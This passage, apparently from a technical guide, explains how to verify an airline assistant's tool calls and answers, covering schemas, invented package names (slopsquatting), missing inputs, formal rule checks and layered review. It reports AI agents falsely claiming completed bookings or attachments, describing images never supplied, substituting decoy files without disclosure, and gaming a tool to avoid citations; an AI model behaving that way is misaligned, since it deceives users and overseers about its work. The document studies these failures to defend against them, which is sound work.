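| The answer reports what the tool returned | The draft message with the stored result | The refund is pending, but the draft says the money has arrived |

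The permission check has to take the customer's identity from her login. If it took the identity from the model's call, anyone could claim a refund by typing another passenger's name.

If the payment system doesn't reply in time, the refund may have failed, or it may have gone through and the reply got lost. The software should look up the refund's status before trying again, or the airline may pay twice.

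### Well-formed and wrong

Developers can enforce the schema while the model is writing by using constrained decoding. At each step, a program works out which tokens the required format allows next, blocks the rest, and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026, *The Format Tax*).

Suppose a model filling in the "amount" field has a 50% chance of starting the right number, a 30% chance of starting a wrong one, and a 20% chance of writing a quotation mark. A quotation mark would begin text, which the schema doesn't allow there, so the program blocks it and divides the other two probabilities by 0.8. This raises the chance of the right number to 62.5% and the chance of a wrong one to 37.5%.

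Both became more likely. The constraint turns some malformed calls into well-formed calls for the wrong amount. The schema check will pass these, whereas the software would have rejected the malformed calls and asked for new ones.

The call for booking QX7R2M would pass a schema that requires a booking number of six capital letters or digits, a positive amount and a known currency, even if the model made up the booking number. A database lookup would nearly always catch the error. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes, so if the airline has two million bookings on file, a random code would match one of them about once in 1,000 attempts.

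A model may copy a booking number from a sample in the tool's description or from earlier in the conversation rather than invent one at random, and the copied number could match a real booking. It is safer to have the software list the logged-in customer's bookings and let the model choose among them, so that the model never writes the number itself.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between valid form and correct content. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema to fill in. The sources were Wikipedia passages, meeting transcripts and text from scanned documents. These are the combined results for four of the models.

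| Model | Output fits the schema | Values exactly right | Outputs with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 79.6% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |

The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the long transcripts. In one case, a model wrote "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", an addition that any schema check would accept.

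These figures probably exaggerate how often the values are false. "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American", and one sample schema includes a free-text field for reasoning, where two good answers would rarely match word for word. The researchers also work for a company whose own model is in the ranking. Still, strict marking alone can't easily explain such a wide gap, especially on the transcripts.

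Constrained decoding can prevent the few remaining schema violations, but only if the software supports every feature of the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests six constrained-decoding frameworks on real schemas and finds both strengths and limitations. Running an ordinary schema validator on the finished call as well adds almost no overhead.

### Does a strict format make answers worse?

Developers have long suspected that requiring a format hurts a model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues tested models on mathematics, science and logic questions, and measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of blocking tokens that would break it. For six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on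 average when asked for a format.

One of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, did lose 59 points in mathematics when the system enforced XML, but it gained two when the system enforced JSON. A developer should therefore test the exact combination of model and format.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking tokens does no harm in a fair comparison. They prove that if the model's reasoning stays the same and the right answer fits the schema, then

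chance of the right answer with blocking = chance without blocking / Z

Z is found by multiplying together the share of probability on allowed tokens at each step of the right answer. The refund example has one such step and Z is 0.8, so the right answer's probability becomes 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. Z can't exceed 1, so blocking can't make the right answer less likely.

In one of their tests, models had to join the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and reasoning, blocking improved the results of all six models, from 60.7% to 66.1% for the smallest and from 86.8% to 89.9% for the largest. But in Lee and colleagues' main comparison, the models had to reason inside the required format, so blocking could disrupt the reasoning as well as the answer. That probably explains most of the disagreement. Blocking may harm very small models more. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid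 schema can force them to write their intermediate steps among field names and quotation marks, which can lead to a wrong answer that still fits the schema.

The practical remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and apply the schema only to the tool call. Lee and colleagues found that this separation recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The proof's other condition, that the right answer fits the schema, is easier to overlook. If a customer hasn't given her booking number, the right entry is "not given". A schema that accepts only six-character codes blocks that entry, so the model has to make up a code. Developers can prevent this by allowing "not given" as a value and having the software ask the customer for the number when the model enters it.

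### Invented software packages

A coding assistant's most dangerous tool-call arguments are often package names. Packages are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, trying to install it normally just fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can therefore register the invented name for a malicious package and wait for someone to install it.

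This attack is known as slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can find names to register by querying popular models at scale and collecting those the models produce most often.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent the names of software packages. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, using programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and others written by a model. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Of the 205,474 distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one model.

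Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was at 4.8%, within the range of the closed models, but smaller open models may be much worse. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look better.

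GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of packages but had the smallest share of responses with an invented package (2.2%). It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

Models repeatedly invent the same package names. Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names, and each of the five models invented the same 104 of them (under 5%). By his counts, those 104 names account for 42% of all the times a model named a nonexistent package. An attacker could reach users of all five models by registering a few dozen of these names.

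So far, few people seem to have registered these names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 had been registered, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have made some of those registrations. Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

A registry lookup misses the most harmful case, in which an attacker has already registered the package name, and so does a decoder that blocks every name missing from the registry. Lookalike packages that aren't malicious can also cause problems. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a small study of models running on local computers, reports that half of the names its detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The existence check passed these packages, but a classifier that used each package's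 name and registry details caught them.

An existence check can also raise false alarms. In Python, a package's import name can differ from its install name. For example, users install "beautifulsoup4" but import "bs4". Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such imports as invented packages and relied on an outdated package list. Correcting these and other mistakes lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

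A company can avoid most of these problems by letting its assistant install packages only from a list of fixed versions that its engineers have approved. The program then checks whether the company trusts that exact package, rather than whether a package with that name exists.

### Choosing a tool that doesn't fit

A list of approved tools is just as useful for checking calls, but it can't show whether the model picked the right tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when the right tool is missing. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools. In one test, the model had no tools, and the request named the missing one. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. The right response was to admit that the needed tool was unavailable. Another model judged whether the response invented a tool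 or misused the irrelevant one.

The researchers trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to see how reasoning affected these errors. The last column shows performance on tasks where the right tools were available.

| Version | Errors with no tools | Errors with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
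| Trained to reason before calling tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with further training to admit that a tool is missing | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training the model to reason made it much better at using tools but much worse at noticing that it had none. Its score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established test of tool use, rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the problem. Adding an instruction to the prompt barely helped. Further training helped more, but it reversed about half of the gain in tool use.

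Yin and colleagues blame the reasoning step, because the two training methods otherwise matched. However, the reasoning version also learned far more from its training, so part of the difference may come from how much the model changed. Another experiment supports their explanation better. Training the model to reason about school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised both error rates. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that reasoning training made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

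The effect can be much smaller. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B raised its error rate from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tools and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool. These are all small or medium-sized open models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

Software easily handles some tool-call errors. If the model calls a nonexistent tool, the call fails. If it calls a calculator to answer a weather question, the call runs but can do little harm. Calling "cancel_booking" when the customer wanted a tax refund is more serious, because the tool exists and the booking is hers. Only a rule about the action, such as requiring her to confirm a cancellation, would stop the call.

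A model can also write the output of an invented tool directly into its answer. The software then receives no call, so the checks on calls don't run.

### When the file never arrives

The model may do the same when a real tool fails or a customer's attachment doesn't upload. OpenAI tested this by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and reported the results in its GPT-5 system card, a safety report published with the model. It classed 87% of answers from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from GPT-5's reasoning version. When OpenAI deliberately broke a web browsing tool, the rates were 61% and 11%.

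OpenAI attributes the improvement to training. It gave the model tasks with missing inputs, broken tools or impossible demands and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tests closely resemble that training, so the model may do worse on other kinds of failure. OpenAI calls all these responses deception, but the rates alone don't show intent to deceive.

A broader test found much higher rates. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind testers commonly use, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models.

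When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis with no sign that the upload had failed.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that ordinary training encourages this behaviour, because a model can often answer correctly from the question alone. Across its ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered correctly this way on 46.1% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on standard image tests after the images were removed. Even a correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model saw the image.

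Newer models may still have this problem. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 was initially more likely than its predecessors to answer questions about missing images. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer". Such a prompt, like a schema that accepts only booking codes, gives the model no permitted way to report that something is missing.

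A program can catch this failure before the model writes anything. It can count the attachments, confirm that each file opens and isn't empty, and check that every tool returned a result instead of an error. If the customer's message mentions a photograph but none is attached, the software can ask her to send it again. But checking that a file opens won't show whether it is the right photograph.

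Agents that can search for files sometimes substitute a different file for the one they were asked to use. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes a test with a decoy file. The agent fails if it uses the decoy without disclosing this or reporting that something went wrong. Software can reveal the substitution by showing the user which files the agent opened.

### Reports of actions that never happened

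An agent can also claim to have done something when it hasn't. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking travel on a website clicked a button and reported seeing the reservation details, although it hadn't taken the snapshot it needed to see the page. It then created two real calendar events marked "confirmed" and told the user the booking was complete. Another agent sent an email saying a handbook was attached, but its call to the email tool included no attachment.

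OpenAI has estimated how often its models mislead users in practice, using an automated monitor that reads their reasoning. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning version and 1.6% from GPT-5.2. These figures include invented facts and overconfident answers as well as false reports about tools, so the rate for tools alone must be lower. On OpenAI's internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were right, but that share would be lower in ordinary use if deception is rarer there.

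OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 had a habit of using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and it added a test for this in its system card for GPT-5.4. A record of a tool call therefore doesn't show that the model did the work the user wanted.

The most reliable remedy is to have the software write the report from the execution log, its record of each call and result. When the payment system returns a status of "pending" and a reference number, the software can insert them into a fixed sentence: "We have requested a refund of $42.50. It is pending, and your reference is 8841." The model can write the rest of the message, but it can't change that sentence. If the log contains no refund request, the sentence doesn't appear.

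The software also has to stop the model from claiming elsewhere in the message that a refund was issued. Finding such claims in free text usually takes a verifier model, which can miss some and raise false alarms. Fixed sentences leave the verifier less text to check.

Some of an agent's reports have to be checked against both the tool log and the text the tool returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". A program can confirm from the log that the agent searched the mailbox and that the search returned three emails. To judge whether the emails are about the deadline, a verifier has to compare the claim with their text.

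*Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes storing a record for each claim that links it to the exact passage it is based on, the version of the source, and the steps the agent had taken by then. An auditor can replay those steps later. In the travel booking case, the record would have linked the word "confirmed" to a page the agent had viewed, or shown that no such page existed.

These checks all depend on an accurate and complete log. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) says that a record of an agent's actions should establish that each action happened, what went in and came out, and the order of the actions. An agent that writes its own log could leave something out, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. For a refund, the airline can compare the agent's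 log with the payment company's list of transactions.

### Checking an answer against rules in formal logic

Database lookups settle questions about particular bookings, but an answer may also state what a company's rules imply. If the company writes those rules in formal logic, a program called a solver can check such statements.

Suppose a customer qualifies for the bereavement fare if, and only if, a close relative has died and she applied before flying. In logical form,

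qualifies = relative AND applied_before

Here the assistant claims that a customer whose father has died qualifies for the fare. The solver takes the rule, the known facts and this claim, and searches for a combination of true and false values that satisfies them all. It then repeats the search with the opposite of the claim.

| When she applied | Can the claim be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Verdict |
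|---|---|---|---|
| After flying | No | Yes | The claim contradicts the rule |
| Before flying | Yes | No | The claim follows from the rule |
| She hasn't said | Yes | Yes | The facts don't settle it |

You can check all eight combinations of three true-or-false values by hand, but solvers can also handle rules with dates, amounts and many exceptions. If a solver reports a contradiction, the claim contradicts the rule and the facts the solver received, whereas a verifier model only estimates whether the claim is supported.

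The weak point is the translation into logic. Somebody has to turn the policy into rules, and a model usually has to turn each customer's question and each draft answer into facts and claims. If the model reads "I applied at the airport on the way home" as applying before flying, the solver's proof will be valid but based on a false fact. If a model translates each statement correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will translate all the statements in a five-statement answer correctly only 86% of the time.

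Writing the rules can expose gaps in the policy. Moffatt bought separate outbound and return tickets, and the rule above doesn't specify whether a customer who applies between the two flights has applied "before flying". Someone at the airline has to decide that before a program can enforce the rule.

Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run models on its cloud. It turns a company's policy document into logical rules, which staff can review, and tests a model's answers against them. Any accuracy figure Amazon publishes for the service is a vendor's claim until independent testers reproduce it. A useful test would start from customers' own words and count every wrong verdict, including those caused by errors in translation into logic. It would also count the share of answers the service couldn't translate at all.

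## Combining the checks and containing what they miss

Developers combine several checks because each one misses some errors. For example, a solver can't catch a mistranslated question, and a registry lookup can't catch a wrong deadline. This approach relies on each check catching some bad answers, the checks missing different ones, and somebody dealing correctly with whatever they flag.

### A thousand questions at the airline

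Suppose the airline's assistant drafts answers to 1,000 questions, and 100 of the drafts are bad. The system declines to answer the 150 questions where its confidence is lowest, 50 of which have bad drafts. That leaves 50 bad drafts and 800 good ones. A verifier catches 80% of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so reviewers receive 40 of each. If they resolve every flag correctly, customers get 10 bad answers.

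The 10 comes from multiplying the share of errors each check misses: 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10. This holds only if the verifier catches 80% of the errors that survived the first check, and those may be harder to catch. If the two checks tend to miss the same errors and the verifier catches only 40%, customers get 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 bad answers. Reviewers can also make mistakes. If they approve a quarter of the 40 bad drafts the verifier caught in the first case, the total rises from 10 to 20.

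The airline's staff now have 150 declined questions and 80 flagged ones to deal with, and the drafts for 140 of those 230 were good. The last column below uses the earlier figures, in which a right answer saves $5 and a wrong one costs $13 on average. A question that reaches a person saves nothing.

| Checks | Bad answers sent | Good answers sent without review | Questions for staff | Net saving |
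|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 | $3,200 |
| Declining only | 50 | 800 | 150 | $3,350 |
| Verifier only, catching 80% | 20 | 855 | 125 | $4,015 |
| Both, verifier catching 80% | 10 | 760 | 230 | $3,670 |
| Both, verifier catching 40% | 30 | 760 | 210 | $3,410 |

A check that is worth having on its own may not be worth adding to another. At these prices, the verifier alone saves more than both checks together. Adding the option to decline prevents 10 more bad answers but gives staff 105 more questions, so it saves money only if a wrong answer costs more than $47.50.

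### Tests of combined systems

*WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early chatbot that combined most of these checks. The chatbot searches Wikipedia and summarises the relevant passages. Separately, a language model answers from memory. The system splits that answer into claims and keeps only those that Wikipedia supports. It then drafts a reply from both sets of facts and revises the draft. If it has found nothing useful, it tells the user that it isn't sure.

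In a test of WikiChat, a model played the user in conversations on 60 topics, and crowdworkers checked the chatbots' claims. Wikipedia supported 97.3% of the claims from the GPT-4 version of WikiChat, compared with 66.1% of the claims GPT-4 made alone. The gap was small on popular topics (98.8% against 94.9%) and much larger on recent ones (98.5% against 47.5%).

GPT-4 alone had neither search nor checks, so this comparison can't show how much each part contributed. It also favours WikiChat, because WikiChat took its facts from the same encyclopedia the graders used. The best evidence for the claim checker is that it rejected about a third of the claims in the model's own answers, though some of the rejected claims may have been true.

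WikiChat was also slower and more expensive than GPT-4. It took 26.6 seconds to reply instead of 5.8, and each claim cost 19.6 cents instead of 0.7. WikiChat made more claims per reply too, so a reply cost about 71 cents, some 40 times as much as GPT-4's. The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the process. It replied in 7.6 seconds, but the share of unsupported claims rose from 2.7% to 8.9%. Checking appears to have become much cheaper since then. A run in Masimov and colleagues' cardiology study cost 1.7 cents.

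*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system. It first answers from memory, and stops there if the model rates its own claims highly enough. Otherwise it searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web if necessary. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks that answer's claims. If no answer passes, the system returns an apology to the user.

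On 586 usable questions, a judge model preferred this system's answer 62.3% of the time and the plain model's answer 11.1% of the time. The rest were ties. The system did best on questions about who held a post between two dates, with an 83.7% win rate. However, that rate leaves out 64 of the 150 questions, which were affected when the search service's quota ran out. The system won on 72 of the full 150, or 48%.

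The test has bigger problems. A small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, handled most of the steps, including writing the answers and extracting their claims. The researchers compared the system only with the same model answering without search. They didn't test a version that searched but skipped the claim check, so the gains may come entirely from search. A judge's preference also doesn't measure how often answers are wrong. Depending on the question set, the retrieved evidence failed to support between 13.6% and 33.1% of the claims in the system's factual answers. The researchers attribute the highest figure to mismatched units and dates in short numerical answers.

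The system also handled false premises badly. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, it found his 2022 win and confirmed it as the second. It searched without first checking whether a question could be answered, a step that Haque and colleagues propose.

Removing one component at a time (an ablation) is a better way to find out what each one adds, but the recent examples are suggestive at best. In *It's Not the Size* (2026), a small Gemma model completed 20 of 24 tasks with planning, verification and recovery steps, and 16 with none of them. Removing either the planning step or the recovery step alone left 19, and a one-task difference could easily be chance. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) studied chains of two or three models that pass text along. Removing the step that splits text into claims raised the hallucination score the most, from 0.272 to 0.338.

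*Text2NGAC* (2026) shows that such results can change with the underlying model. Its system turns written security policies into access rules that software can enforce. With an earlier version of the model, removing retrieval lowered accuracy on one set of policies from 80.8% to 18.4%. When the researchers repeated the ablation with another version, the single-model steps contributed much less. Only the layer that combined and refined several models' outputs made a stable contribution across both versions. A developer who changes models should therefore test again which checks are worth keeping.

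*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) combined claim splitting, evidence checking and abstention, and tested six models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between models, but declining the least confident cases cut errors substantially while still answering a moderate share of all cases. This supports abstention as a useful part of a combined system. How much each part adds to an assistant built on a leading 2026 model is still uncertain, because none of these studies removes retrieval, abstention and claim checking one at a time from such an assistant and has people grade the answers.

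### Checks that share a blind spot

Two checks that look separate can depend on the same judgement. In Abdaljalil and colleagues' system, one small model judges whether each piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The system uses those judgements both to reach a verdict and to calculate its confidence in that verdict. If the small model wrongly classifies a sentence as strong support, it produces both the wrong verdict and the high confidence that lets that verdict through.

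Haque and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. It skips search when the model's confidence in its first answer is high enough, as it did for 20% of one set of general questions. This saves time, but a wrong answer with high confidence then bypasses every later check. Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same document, such as last year's fare page.

Using a second model as the verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the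 rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so a second model would usually miss a smaller share of the first one's errors. Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong and model B, the checker, gets 50 of those wrong too. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, B endorses 30 of A's errors. If they picked among the wrong answers at random, B would endorse about 17.

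The result here also depends on the denominator. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of cases where at least one model is wrong. If B also missed 20 questions that A got right, this measure would be 30/120, or 25%, for the same two models.

Choosing a verifier from another company helps less than expected. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. Sharing a basic design added another 8 points on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Models used as judges overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever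 they would have made the same mistake. They overrated models from their own company or family the most.

Agreement between a model's own answers can mislead in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed, so strong agreement gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right. In a smaller, exploratory check on newer Claude models, the two smaller ones picked the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

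Agreement between models works much better for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. Only 16.5% were accurate overall, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models gave. Models are much less likely to agree by accident on a false title than on a wrong multiple-choice answer, because a question has only a few wrong options but a model can invent any number of titles. They still sometimes invent the same thing, as when all five of Churilov's models named the same 104 nonexistent software packages. Agreement also doesn't show that a paper supports the claim it is cited for.

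The safest way to avoid shared errors is probably to base the checks on different evidence. A model's mistake about a booking won't carry over to the booking database, whichever company trained the model.

### People as the last check

The third premise relies heavily on the people who read the flagged drafts, and on the customers who read everything else. Semnani and colleagues had 40 people chat about a recent topic with either WikiChat or GPT-4, without telling them which. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and only 42.9% of GPT-4's, yet the average ratings were 3.8 out of 5 for WikiChat and 3.4 for GPT-4. Some participants praised GPT-4 conversations that contained many plausible errors they hadn't noticed. Six WikiChat users complained that it hadn't answered some requests directly, although Wikipedia didn't contain the information they wanted.

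These were ordinary users of 2023 chatbots. A trained reviewer who sees a flag should be more careful, but the experts in *DeepFact* were right about only 60.8% of test claims when they worked without a verifier's reasons.

Fan and colleagues took around ten hours to check just over 120 claims by hand, or about five minutes per claim. At that speed, the airline's 80 flags would take nearly seven hours to check, half of it spent on answers that were correct. Looking up a fare rule should be quicker than reading a research paper, but a reviewer who finds that half the flags are false may start approving drafts without opening the fare page.

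### Invented references that passed review

Published references show how often people skip this work, because anyone can check later whether the sources exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Their program extracted each title and searched for it in two large publication databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and corrected badly extracted titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, which the program looked up in Google Scholar.

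An unmatched title may still belong to a real but obscure work, so the researchers didn't label individual references as invented. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models became common. From that rise, they estimated 146,932 invented references in these collections for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. By August, the estimated rate was between 0.2% and 0.4% in three of the four collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which holds mainly social science and law papers.

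Moderators at arXiv, which hosts papers before peer review, let through an estimated 78.8% of the invented references, although they don't systematically check reference lists. When journals published papers from bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Most affected papers contained only a few, which makes them hard to find by sampling. A program can check every reference, while a reviewer who checks five out of 50 at random has only a 10% chance of finding a single invented one.

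Automatic lookup would have caught most of these references, since Zhao and colleagues detected the rise that way. Editors would still have to examine each unmatched title, because many would be real. Lookup may also become less reliable. Invented titles already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues' program accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would pass an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

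In June 2026, the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report whose problems went beyond its references. *Total Experience*, published in October 2025, described how companies were using AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, while 28 had altered titles or other wrong details and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it had an interest in finding errors. But Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* says that the *Financial Times* verified the findings, and that the bank UBS and Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's descriptions of them inaccurate.

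A title lookup would have flagged up to 40 of the 45 citations, which should have been enough to stop publication. It wouldn't have shown which claims were false. GPTZero also compared 33 of the sources it could identify with what the report claimed.

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to find (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered title or details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

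Only one of the five citations that would have passed the lookup fully supported its claim, while 11 of the altered citations led to sources that fully supported theirs. For example, the report cited a real 2019 press release from a Japanese railway for claims about AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. A person or a verifier model has to read the source to catch that. Lookup also can't catch errors in claims that have no citation. The report described Emirates' assistant Sara as a chatbot that can change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot and can't change them.

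KPMG already had a rule against this. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* quotes a spokesperson saying the firm expects its staff to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". It also reports that KPMG's competitor EY had withdrawn a report with apparently invented footnotes a month earlier, and that Deloitte had to refund the Australian government in 2025 over AI-generated content in a report. A written rule evidently isn't enough unless something prevents publication until the checks are done.

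Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* article in which a top law firm said that AI hallucinations had created errors in a court filing. Looking up every case in a legal database would catch an invented one before a judge sees it, but not a real case cited for something the court never decided. Magesh and colleagues found that this second error was common in the legal research tools they tested.

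### Limiting the damage

Some bad answers and actions will get past every check, so a careful developer also limits the harm they can do. For example, the tool checks described earlier reject a refund that breaks a rule, but they let through a mistaken refund that follows the rules.

One protection is to make actions reversible. If the assistant cancels a booking, the airline can hold the seat for a day before reselling it, so a customer who never asked to cancel can get it back. The airline can also delay a refund overnight. Neither measure helps a customer who has already read a wrong deadline and bought a ticket.

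For actions that the airline can't undo, it can require a person's approval above a certain amount. If a share e of the assistant's refunds are mistaken, an approver catches a share d of those, and each approval costs c, then approval pays for refunds of amount A when

e × d × A > c

Suppose 1% of refunds are mistaken, approvers catch every mistake, and each approval costs $5. The airline should then require approval for refunds above $500. If approvers catch only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to $1,000, because each approval prevents less harm.

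Refunds below the approval threshold can still add up. A fault might issue 1,000 mistaken refunds of $150 overnight, for a total of $150,000. A limit of $5,000 a day would stop that after 33 refunds. Ordinary software, not the model, has to keep the running total and block any payment that would exceed the limit.

Logs let staff correct answers after customers have received them. Suppose the airline discovers in June that last year's fare page is still on its server. If the log records the page and version each claim came from, staff can find every customer who got the 90-day answer and write to them before they fly. If it records only the conversations, staff have to search them all for different wordings of the same mistake.

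When the system hands a question to a person, it should pass on the conversation, the passages it found, its draft and the reason for the flag, so that the customer doesn't have to explain everything again. It should also tell the customer what hasn't happened yet, for example that nobody has started her refund. For expensive decisions, it may be worth showing the reviewer the fare page before the draft, so that the reviewer doesn't read a fluent wrong answer first.

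After release, the airline needs to check some of the unflagged answers, because that is where the errors the verifier misses end up. In the earlier example, 10 of the 770 unflagged answers are bad, or 1.3%. A random sample of 100 answers at that rate has a 27% chance of containing no errors. The airline would need to check about 230 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If shared blind spots had raised the rate to 30 in 790, or 3.8%, a sample of 100 would have only about a 2% chance of containing none.

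To test its reviewers, the airline can slip drafts with known errors into their queue and count how many they approve, while keeping these drafts from reaching customers. It should repeat both tests whenever it changes the model, the fare pages or the search system. Customer ratings are a poor substitute, because people rated GPT-4 highly when more than half of its claims lacked support.
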